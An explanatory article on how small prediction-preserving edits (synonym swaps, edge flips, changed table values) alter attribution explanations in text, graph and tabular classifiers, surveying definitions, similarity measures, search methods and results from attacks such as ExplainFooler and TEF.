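# How small discrete edits change attributions in text, graph and tabular models

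## What does it mean for an explanation of a text, graph or table prediction to be fragile?

An explanation of a prediction is fragile when a small edit to the input changes the explanation a great deal but leaves the predicted class the same. The prediction comes from a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "repay" or "default" for a loan application. Many classifiers are neural networks whose calculations nobody can read directly, so people who rely on them often run a second procedure, called an explainer, that scores how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. These scores are called attributions, and they make up the explanation. The features are words or pieces of words (tokens) in a text, usually edges in a graph, and columns in a table.

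In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "press the delete key", which it labelled negative with a confidence of 0.99. A program that searches for damaging word swaps then replaced "press" with "hit". The label stayed negative, at 0.95, but the correlation between the words' attribution scores before and after the swap was -0.05, where 1 means the same pattern of scores and 0 means no linear relation. The classifier was one of six designs they tested. The largest, RoBERTa, has about 125 million parameters, which is tiny by later standards.

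### What the explainers compute

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced gradient saliency to deep learning, using it to highlight the areas of an image relevant to a class. A text model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with each of those numbers, and a token's saliency is the sum of the absolute values of its rates.

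Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network of one variable. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives no credit to the only variable there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input:

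$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model's output for the class, *x* the input, *b* the baseline (for text, often an embedding of zeros), and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy network the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 between baseline and input gives the variable an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

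Many text models also contain attention layers, which mix information from different tokens in proportions that the network computes for each input. These proportions, called attention weights, are positive and sum to 1, so they can easily be read as attributions. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) argues against this reading because the weights agreed poorly with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting one word at a time, and because very different weights could produce almost the same output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputes that conclusion. Their debate concerns varying the weights or the model while the input stays fixed, whereas fragility concerns what happens when the input changes.

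LIME needs no access to the network's insides. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the explainer deletes random subsets of words, records the model's output *f*(*z*) for each shortened text *z*, and fits a linear model *g* that predicts the output from which words remain. The fit minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

where the weight π(*z*) is larger for texts closer to the original. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. In their illustration a model predicts flu from a patient's record, and LIME gives "sneeze" and "headache" positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same unedited text need not agree exactly.

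A common choice for tables is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*C* is the set of all columns, *S* is a subset that leaves out column *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the columns in *S*. The fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which one could reveal the columns. Suppose a lender's model predicts default with probability 0.3 on average, 0.5 given only the applicant's income, 0.4 given only their age, and 0.8 given both. Income adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.3. Age adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its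 attribution is 0.2. Together, the two attributions account for the rise from 0.3 to 0.8. With many columns, there are too many subsets to evaluate, so software has to approximate. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression recovers the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights.

A graph neural network classifies a node (such as a person in a social network) or a whole graph (such as a molecule) by repeatedly passing information along the edges. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, point out that plain gradients work poorly on such inputs because an edge is either present or absent, and the gradient can be very large but only over a very small interval. Their explainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 that reduces the edge's influence, then adjusts the values by gradient descent to preserve the prediction while a penalty keeps the mask small.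 The edges that end up with high values are the explanation. GNNExplainer repeats this process for every prediction, while PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one network that scores the edges for all of them.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, write the objective of this whole family as

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=\ell\big(f(G_M),y\big)+R(M)$$

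*M* is the mask, *G<sub>M</sub>* is the graph with its edges down-weighted according to the mask, ℓ is the penalty for predictions that move away from the label *y*, and *R* is a term that constrains the mask. The explainer then returns the *k* edges with the highest mask values.

### The formal definition

One notation covers all of these. Write *s* for the input, *F* for the classifier, *l* for the class it predicts and *A*(*s*, *F*, *l*) for the resulting list of attributions. Following Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, the fragility of an explanation is the answer to a search problem:

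$$\max_{s'\in N(s)}\; d\big[A(s',F,l),\,A(s,F,l)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i F_i(s')=\arg\max_i F_i(s)$$

The edited input is *s*′, and *N*(*s*) is the neighbourhood of *s*, the set of all edits the test allows, such as synonym swaps in at most a tenth of the words. The function *d* measures how far apart two lists of attributions are. *F<sub>i</sub>* is the output for class *i*, and the condition on the right requires the top class to stay the same after the edit, which makes the edit prediction-preserving. No natural threshold separates robust explanations from fragile ones. It is usually impossible to try every allowed edit, so a published attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and failing to find a damaging edit is weak evidence that none exists.

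The condition requires the predicted class to stay the same but allows the confidence to change. In an example from *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021), three word swaps turn "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative, but the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. If Integrated Gradients were applied to that probability with the same baseline, completeness alone would lower the sum of the scores by about 0.41. Some of the change in the scores in such a case therefore reflects a real drop in the model's confidence.

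The plain maximum also treats a barely noticeable edit and a clumsy one alike, provided both fall inside *N*(*s*). In the paper with the "delete key" example, Ivankay and colleagues therefore divide the change in attributions by the distance between the two texts. Replacing "press" with "hit" gives a ratio of 30. An older attack turned the same sentence into "newspaper the delete key". That edit changed the word scores less (a correlation of 0.6) and the meaning more, giving a ratio of 1.1.

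For graphs, Li and colleagues measure the distance between explanations by counting the explanatory edges that drop out after an edit. The attacker maximises this count, *k* − |*E<sub>S</sub>* ∩ *E*′<sub>*S*</sub>|, where *E<sub>S</sub>* is the set of *k* explanatory edges before the edit and *E*′<sub>*S*</sub> is the set afterwards. The attacker may add or remove edges up to a fixed perturbation budget, but must keep the prediction correct and the overall structure similar. Deleting the explanatory edges themselves is not allowed, since that would change the explanation trivially.

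### Measuring the distance between two explanations

For texts and tables, researchers mostly use correlations and overlaps. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. With *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* for the scores of the *i*-th word before and after the edit, and bars for averages,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

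The Pearson correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. In both of their papers, Ivankay and colleagues convert it to a distance, *d* = (1 − *r*)/2, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.525 in the "delete key" case. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Spearman's version, the most common, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σδ²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where δ is the change in a word's rank and *n* is the number of words. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scored features that the two explanations have in common.

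Take an invented example in which "The plot is painfully slow" becomes "The story is painfully slow":

| Word | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| plot / story | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4 | 5 |
| painfully | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| slow | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |

Both columns of scores average 0.3, and their Pearson correlation is *r* = 0.06/0.50 = 0.12, which looks like a severe change in the explanation. The squared rank changes sum to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, which looks like a moderate change. The top-2 overlap is 0.5 because "slow" stays in the pair and "story" replaces "painfully". The top-3 overlap is 1.

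A figure for fragility means little unless the measure is named, because measures respond to different changes. Pearson correlation depends heavily on the one or two largest scores, while top-*k* overlap with a large *k* misses reordering among the top features. Chance levels also differ. Two unrelated orderings of *n* features have a rank correlation of 0 on average, but their top-*k* lists share *k*/*n* of their features on average, so the top halves of two lists would have an overlap of about 0.5 by chance. Sinha and colleagues use this top-half overlap. They also set negative rank correlations to 0 before averaging, which makes their attack look somewhat weaker than the raw correlations would.

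Correlations are less reliable for short texts, because changing one of only five numbers can shift the result widely. This may affect the "delete key" sentence. It is much less of a concern for the sports report of about 35 words that Ivankay and colleagues print beside it. In that report, a few word swaps lowered the correlation to 0.02, while confidence was still 0.95.

### How this differs from an ordinary adversarial example

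The better-known adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes this attack and the attack on explanations in one notation, with *f* for the model, *g* for the explainer and *x*′ for the altered version of input *x*. The ordinary attack seeks *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′), while the attack on the explanation seeks *g*(*f*, *x*) ≠ *g*(*f*, *x*′) with *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*′). Comparing the model's outputs with known answers exposes only the ordinary attack, because the attack on the explanation leaves every answer right. The survey also covers attacks that tamper with the model or its training data rather than the input, which the definition above excludes.

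Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the idea of fragile explanations for image classifiers, changing pixels by amounts too small to see. Sinha and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2021. By 2024, Li and colleagues had applied it to graphs, as had *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024).

### Why similar inputs should have similar explanations

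*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the "prediction assumption", which people who read explanations take for granted. It holds that a model gives similar outputs for two similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. An explanation is supposed to represent that reasoning, so under this assumption, an explainer that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its predictions.

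One example of the stakes is a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects how the model works. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it carries legal consequences. Li and colleagues describe a social network whose classifier flags a user as malicious. A sound explanation would point to the user's links with other malicious accounts. If an attacker adds links to ordinary users and the explainer highlights those instead, a moderator may flag people who did nothing. There is some evidence that readers would be deceived. Baniecki and Biecek cite an experiment in which 140 crowd workers gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. However, the experimenters altered those explanations directly rather than by editing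 the reviews.

Two similar sentences can get the same label for different reasons, and a faithful explainer should then give them different scores. Sinha and colleagues also ask whether the model or the explainer causes a large change in scores, and a low correlation between the scores before and after an edit cannot settle this. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, so a determined search will always find some input where the explanation and the model disagree. They would rather know how faithful an explainer is, for which tasks and in which regions of the input space. They also note that robustness tests are difficult to apply to language because text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can.

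## What extra constraints does an attacker face when inputs are discrete?

An attacker who wants to change the explanation of an image can follow the gradient and change thousands of pixels slightly. Words, edges and categories cannot change by small amounts (an applicant's employment type cannot shift by one percent), so the attacker has to search through whole edits. The edited input must also be close to the original, be something that could really occur, and allow a fair comparison of the old and new scores. Much of the evidence on tables comes from attacks that try to make the prediction wrong. Their rules for a valid row also apply to attacks on explanations, but their success rates do not.

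### Searching without small steps

Following a text model's gradient leads to a point in the embedding space where there is usually no word, and the nearest word may affect the scores quite differently. The attacker therefore has to try real words, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are more than 10⁴⁴⁷ possible 100-word texts. In their paper with the "delete key" example, Ivankay and colleagues discuss a 100-word text with at most 15% of its words swapped, and they try 15 candidates per word. That still leaves 15¹⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, edited texts for each choice of 15 positions, and there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose the positions. Testing each text requires running both the classifier and the explainer.

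The counts for graphs start lower and grow with the number of nodes. A graph of 20 nodes has 190 pairs of nodes, and the attacker can flip any pair by adding an edge or removing the existing one. Two flips give 17,955 options, compared with about 1.2 × 10¹¹ in a graph of 1,000 nodes. At one second per explanation, testing every two-flip option would take about five hours for the small graph and 4,000 years for the large one. The count is often smaller when the model classifies a single node, because explainers usually look only at the part of the graph within two or three steps of that node. With no limit on the number of flips, *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* puts the number of possible sets of flips on the order of 2<sup>n×n</sup> for *n* nodes.

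Li and colleagues offer a proof that the graph problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. They turn the attack into the knapsack problem, which involves picking the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. The items are the possible flips. A flip's value is the number of explanatory edges it pushes out of the explanation, its weight is how far it moves the classifier towards another label, and the limit is the point at which the label changes. To get this form, they assume a specially built explainer and a linear classifier, and they remove the edge budget.

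The proof has a gap because the values in its construction add up to at most *k*, the number of explanatory edges, and dynamic programming quickly solves knapsack problems with such small values. The conclusion is probably still right for arbitrary neural networks, which can encode hard logic puzzles, but it has little bearing on an attack with two edges. For a fixed budget of ξ flips, the number of options grows roughly as *n*<sup>2ξ</sup>, so an attacker can in principle try them all. This soon becomes impractical. Ten flips, the budget that Li and colleagues use on a large network of products, would give about 3 × 10⁵⁰ options in a graph of only 1,000 nodes.

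For text, attackers usually use greedy search. The attacker first blanks out each word separately and ranks the words by how much the explanation changes. The attacker then goes down the ranking, tries the candidate replacements for each word, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. For the 100-word text, this requires computing about 100 + 15 × 15 = 325 explanations. Greedy search can miss a pair of swaps that have no effect separately but a large effect together.

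Another option is continuous relaxation, which replaces each yes-or-no choice with a probability. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* treats the set of edge flips as a random graph in which each flip happens independently with its own probability. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow gradients again, provided that the explainer is also differentiable. The paper targets PGExplainer partly for this reason. The attacker then samples flips from the final probabilities to get ordinary graphs. This last step can weaken the attack, because a half-present edge can have an effect that neither its presence nor its absence has.

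*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a table row into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the row from it. These numbers are continuous, so the attack can shift them slightly before the network rebuilds the row with the most probable category in each column. The autoencoder limits the quality of the result, because it may fail to reproduce even the unedited row.

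Genetic search needs no gradients. It repeatedly combines and mutates a population of edited rows and keeps the best. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared MOEVA, a genetic attack on predictions, with a new gradient attack. The gradient attack was 75 times faster, but MOEVA succeeded more often. On botnet-detection data with 360 rules defining possible traffic, the gradient attack did not lower the accuracy of any of five neural networks, so all five would have seemed robust if tested with it alone. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran both attacks together on that data. One network's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% and another's from 95% to 41%, while two networks' accuracy did not change.

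The same search would take more computation to attack explanations than to attack predictions, because each candidate row would need its own explanation. The benchmark's genetic attack runs for 100 generations with 100 new rows in each, so it would need about 10,000 explanations for every row it attacks.

### Measuring closeness without pixels

For images, researchers usually cap the change with a norm, such as the largest change to any single pixel, and assume that two images within a small enough cap look the same. In text, changing one letter can change the meaning, as from "not" to "now", while changing almost every letter can preserve it, as from "film" to "movie". Attacks on text therefore rely on several partial checks of whether the meaning has changed, rather than on a count of changed letters.

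The attack on predictions in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) keeps a replacement only if it is the same part of speech as the original word and the sentence similarity between the edited and original text stays above a threshold. In the earlier of their two papers, Ivankay and colleagues apply the same part-of-speech filter to attacks on explanations. They take candidate replacements from synonym embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The adjustment is necessary because ordinary word vectors place words that appear in similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "cheap" and "expensive".

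The filters still let through some strange edits. In a news report headed "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location", the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". Both words are proper nouns, but the edit changes which politician the report is about. The correlation between the old and new scores fell to -0.07. In a film review, the attack changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage".

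A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists indicates how similar the texts are in meaning. The later paper by Ivankay and colleagues rescales this similarity to run from 0 to 1, subtracts it from 1 to get a distance, and divides the change in attributions by that distance. When the texts are close, a small difference in similarity changes this ratio a lot. "Hit the delete key" has a similarity of 0.98 to the original, and an encoder that put it at 0.99 would have doubled the ratio. Encoders can also give a high similarity to texts that differ in fact. The edited sports report mentioned earlier has a similarity of 0.97, although "ben vs. the streak" has become "ben vs. the steelers", which sets the Pittsburgh quarterback against his own team.

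The same paper adds two checks on fluency. The first uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure how much the edit raises perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The second uses a grammar checker to count new errors. Both help to catch clumsy edits such as "newspaper the delete key", but a fluent edit can still change the meaning of the sentence.

For graphs, the main limit is the edge budget, the number of edges an attacker may flip, and researchers do not agree on what counts as small. Li and colleagues allow two flips in graphs of online discussions with about 152 edges, and ten in the product network, with about 126,000. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* reports that an earlier study treated random flips of 20% of the edges as minor damage.

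Li and colleagues also require the edited graph to pass a test on node degrees. A node's degree is its number of edges, and in many large networks the share of nodes with degree *x* falls off as a power of *x*. The test fits one power law to the degrees in the original graph, one to those in the edited graph, and one to both sets pooled. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the two separate fits instead of the pooled one, and an edited graph passes if the statistic is below about 0.000157.

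Two random samples of degrees from the same power law would differ by more than this threshold 99 times out of 100. The paper describes this as more than 99% structural similarity, but the test is very strict about degrees and doesn't measure any other structure. If an attacker deletes the edges a–b and c–d and adds a–d and c–b, every node keeps its degree, so the statistic is exactly zero even though the connections have changed. The test also makes little sense for molecules, where most atoms have between one and four bonds and there is no power law to preserve.

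In tables, it is hard to measure changes to numbers and categories with the same distance. Most programs use one-hot encoding, which turns a column with three categories into three columns, with a 1 in the column for the row's category and zeros in the others. He, Stevens and colleagues point out that going from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) is always a large jump. Its Euclidean length is √2, about 1.41, however similar the two categories are, whereas raising an income by 5% of the column's range is a move of 0.05. A distance cap loose enough to allow a change of category therefore also lets the numbers move a long way, and a tighter cap blocks changes of category. The attacks in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* use a cap of 0.5, which would rule out every change of category if applied to unscaled one-hot columns.

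*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five attacks on predictions, all first developed for images, change categorical and numerical features. In tests on neural networks using census records (the Adult dataset) and records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), four of the attacks changed 0 to 1% of categorical features and generally 72 to 99% of numerical ones. The fifth, PGD, changed about half of the categorical features, probably because it produced impossible rows. Adult's eight categorical columns become 99 after encoding, and two valid rows can differ in at most 16 of those, far fewer than half.

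The benchmark uses four measures of closeness: the distance between the two rows, the number of changed features, how unusual the edited row is given the correlations in the data, and how large each change is relative to the column's normal spread. A row can be close by one measure and far by another. Three of the attacks kept every change within a fixed cap, but nearly all of their edited rows on Adult and COMPAS were statistical outliers. For the other two attacks, 6 to 51% were outliers. When Simonetto and colleagues reviewed such measures in 2024, nobody had checked them against human judgement, so it is unclear which, if any, matches what a loan officer would notice.

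### Keeping the input possible

Validity is a weak constraint for text, because people can type almost anything. It mainly rules out attacks that shift the embeddings directly, since the result may not match any text a user could enter. But a valid edit can still be unrealistic. The original sports report contains "hasn # 39;t", where 39 is left over from the HTML code for an apostrophe, and one of the attack's edits changed it to "hasn # 34". That is a possible input, but it is better evidence of badly cleaned data than of how the classifier processes English.

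In graphs, whether an edit is valid depends on what an edge represents. In a molecule, an added bond can give a carbon atom five bonds, which is chemically invalid. In the product network, an edge means that customers bought two items together, so an attacker would have to arrange purchases to add one. Li and colleagues set general constraints on budgets, degrees and predictions, which do not account for what an edge represents.

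Tables have the strictest rules. Simonetto and colleagues sort them into four kinds: some features must not change, each feature has a permitted range, each has a data type (such as a whole number or one category from a list), and some features depend on others. In their benchmark's phishing data, a hostname cannot be longer than the address that contains it, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. In the botnet data, a packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes, and an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections. In the loan data, the lender controls 19 features, so an applicant cannot change them. The number of relations between features varies across the five datasets, from 7 in the malware data, which has 24,222 features, to 360 in the botnet data, which has 756.

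The gradient attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* subtracts a penalty from its objective for each of these rules that a row breaks, in proportion to how badly the row breaks it. After every step, it also repairs the row by recalculating any column that a formula defines in terms of others. With these repairs, better control of the step size and a second, random starting point, the attack reduced one network's accuracy on the loan data to 0.2%. An older gradient attack that used only penalties left it at 68.3%.

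*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens when an attack ignores the constraints of tabular data. The researchers attacked a tree-based model that detects network intrusions, using 1,000 records of network traffic with two numerical and two categorical features. Without constraints, HopSkipJump, an attack that comes from work on images, put values of up to 247,739 into one-hot columns that can hold only 0 or 1. In a second version, the researchers rounded the results and kept one category per categorical feature. They also ran A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data. The table gives the results for attacks that aim for any wrong class.

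| Attack | Typical distance from the original | Predictions changed | After the discount for unrealistic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no rules | 147 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, rules applied afterwards | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The 0.12% understates the share of records that were both valid and misclassified, because the researchers' tool multiplies that share by a factor that shrinks once the distance passes a threshold, here about 4. At a distance of 147, this divides the share by nearly 700, and a different formula would have given a different figure. The last row matters more because it shows that the rules did not protect this model. The attack that kept to the rules changed the most predictions and took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

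Ignoring these constraints can distort a test in either direction. Counting impossible records as successful attacks makes the model look weaker than it is, while discarding them but still using an attack that produces them makes it look stronger. Silva and colleagues rate robustness from 0 to 100, and in the worst case their model scored 73 against attacks that ignored the constraints and 13 against attacks that followed them. Simonetto and colleagues count every invalid row as a failed attack. For networks with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and robustness to attacks that follow them. Tests of explanations need the same care, because an explainer also produces scores for impossible records.

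### Matching old scores to new ones

Explanations of an image before and after an attack are simple to compare because the pixel positions stay the same, but editing a text changes the list of features itself. Ivankay and colleagues therefore forbid inserting and deleting tokens, because either would change the text's length and a correlation needs two lists of equal length. Allowing only swaps lets them compare explanations position by position, but this relies on the substantial assumption that the new word is the same feature as the one it replaced.

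In the invented example from the previous section, where "plot" became "story", the measured similarity between the two attributions depends heavily on whether the replaced word is included. The Pearson correlation is 0.12 over all five words but 0.86 over the four words that the sentences share, and the rank correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Most of the apparent change came from the replaced word, whose score rose from 0.2 to 0.9. Whether that counts as fragility depends on whether "story" should have the score that "plot" had. A cautious study would report the correlations both with and without the replaced word.

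Models such as BERT split rare words into pieces, so a misspelling or an unusual synonym can turn one token into three, and the researcher must then combine three scores into one. If the pieces score 0.3, 0.2 and -0.1, their sum is 0.4, their average is 0.13, and the largest is 0.3. For Integrated Gradients, the sum is the natural choice because it keeps the total equal to the change in the model's output. For saliency, which has no negative scores, the sum tends to grow with the number of pieces. Attention weights sum to 1 over the whole text, so extra pieces can lower the weights of all the other words even if nothing of substance has changed.

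When an attacker adds or deletes an edge in a graph, that edge's scores before and after the attack can't be compared, because one of them doesn't exist. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the original explanatory edges that drop out of the explanation. But if the attacker adds two edges and the explainer ranks both in the top *k*, they push out two of the original ones. In the discussion graphs, where *k* is 10 and the attacker can flip at most two edges, this alone can account for a 20% change, even though the explainer may be right to highlight the new edges.

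Tables keep the same columns after an edit, so scores are easier to match, but one-hot encoding can make this harder. If an applicant goes from "employed" to "self-employed", the score may move from one encoded column to another. Adding up the scores within each original column before comparing them removes this artefact. Calculated columns are harder to handle. A change to the loan amount also changes the monthly instalment, so what the applicant sees as a single edit can change two scores.

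### Ruling out trivial wins

Li and colleagues forbid deleting the edges that an explanation identifies, because doing so is bound to change the explanation and reveals nothing about the explainer. Their attack succeeds only if those edges remain in the graph and the explainer no longer selects them. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* requires an attack to be small, preserve the prediction and change the explanation substantially, but these conditions alone do not rule out deleting the explanatory edges.

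The same shortcut exists in tables. For a linear model with independent columns, a column's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the applicant's value minus the average. Setting income to the average therefore reduces its score to zero, which is a large but correct change in the explanation. To test the explainer, the attacker has to leave income alone and try to move it from the top of the list by changing other columns.

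Attacks on text face looser constraints than attacks on graphs. An attacker cannot delete words but can replace even important ones. The greedy search starts with the words whose removal changes the explanation most, and these will often be the ones with high scores. The synonym filter is the only check that a replacement plays the same part in the sentence, and it allowed "clinton" to replace "rumsfeld". A rule as strict as the one for graphs would forbid replacing the highest-scored words.

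## How do synonym swaps change the word scores of a text classifier?

Replacing up to a tenth of the words with near-synonyms partly reorders a small text classifier's word scores without changing the predicted class. Some of that reordering happens even with randomly chosen replacements, so an attack's results mean little without a random baseline.

Most of the evidence comes from three attacks published in 2021 and 2022: ExplainFooler, TextExplanationFooler (TEF) and TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA). All three use the greedy search described in the previous section, but differ in how they order the words, where they get the replacements and how they measure the change.

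### ExplainFooler and its random baseline

The ExplainFooler attack, by Sinha and colleagues, ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the model's output, then replaces them with synonyms in that order, starting with the largest change. It leaves function words such as "the" unchanged. For each other word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in the synonym embeddings and drops those with a different part of speech. It then runs the explainer on every remaining version of the text that keeps its label. For each number of changed words, up to half of the text, it keeps the version whose word scores changed most.

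The attack comes with two measures of change. One is the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between the old and new scores. The other compares the "location of mass" of the two explanations:

$$LOM(I)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} t\,i_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} i_t}$$

Here *i<sub>t</sub>* is the score of the token at position *t*, and *n* is the number of tokens. The result is the scores' centre of gravity along the sentence, which the attack is designed to move as far as possible. In the invented example from the first section, where "The plot is painfully slow" became "The story is painfully slow", the centre moves from 3.27, near "painfully", to 1.80, near "is". The L2 norm of the change in the scores is 0.94.

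The location of mass can miss large changes in word scores. If all the credit moves from the middle word equally to the first and last words, the centre stays where it was. The measure can also exaggerate small changes, because Integrated Gradients can give negative scores, which can bring the sum in the denominator close to zero. Scores of 0.5 at position 0 and -0.4 at position 10 put the centre at -40, far outside the sentence.

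Sinha and colleagues tested single sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), short news reports (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDB). The table gives results for two of their classifiers, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT). Each figure is the average rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after the edit, for texts with less than 10% of their words changed. For the random baseline, the program picked one of the surviving versions at random instead of the one with the largest change.

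| Data | Model | L2 norm | Location of mass | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The L2 version of the attack lowered the correlation by 19 to 36%, measured from the correlation of 1 that an unedited text has with itself. Sinha and colleagues summarise this as a drop of over 20%. But random picks alone lowered it by 14 to 29%, and searching for the worst version lowered it by only a further 0.02 to 0.17. Even the random picks aren't typical of everyday rewording, because the attack starts with the words that matter most to the prediction. These figures exclude very short texts, because one swap changes at least 10% of a text of ten words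 or fewer.

When 40 to 50% of the words were changed, DistilBERT's correlation on SST-2 fell to 0.31, compared with 0.47 for random picks. With that many changes, the edited text often has little to do with the original.

Synonym swaps changed the set of important words less than they changed the ranking of words by score. For DistilBERT on SST-2, with under 10% of words changed, the higher-scoring half of the words before the edit had an overlap of 0.77 with the higher-scoring half after it. The overlap was 0.81 when the swaps were picked at random, and it would be about 0.5 by chance if the two halves were unrelated.

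A fall in the model's confidence can explain part of a change in word scores, as in the "tedious film" example from the first section. DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps. RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98, yet its word scores moved about as much as DistilBERT's when the attack changed under 10% of the words. A fall in confidence is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of RoBERTa's changes.

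LIME gave similar correlations on SST-2 (for DistilBERT, 0.64 with the search and 0.79 without), but its sampling noise also affects them. The table meant to show LIME's top-half overlaps on SST-2 contains an exact copy of the rank correlations, so the overlaps are unknown.

### TEF: which word, or which replacement?

TEF, an attack by Ivankay and colleagues, ranks words by setting each word's embedding to zero in turn and measuring how far the whole list of attributions moves. ExplainFooler ranks them only by the effect on the prediction. A word with little effect on the prediction can still shift its neighbours' scores, and TEF would rank such a word near the top. TEF then tries 15 synonyms per word and keeps the one that most lowers the Pearson correlation between the original and new attributions. It is a black-box attack because it uses only the outputs of the model and the explainer.

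The tests covered five datasets, whose texts averaged from 22 words (short film reviews) to 919 words (news articles labelled reliable or unreliable). The six classifiers were a convolutional network, two recurrent networks (LSTMs, which read a text word by word), and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The explainers were saliency, Integrated Gradients and, for the models that have it, attention. The random baseline took the words in random order and replaced each with a random synonym that passed the same filters.

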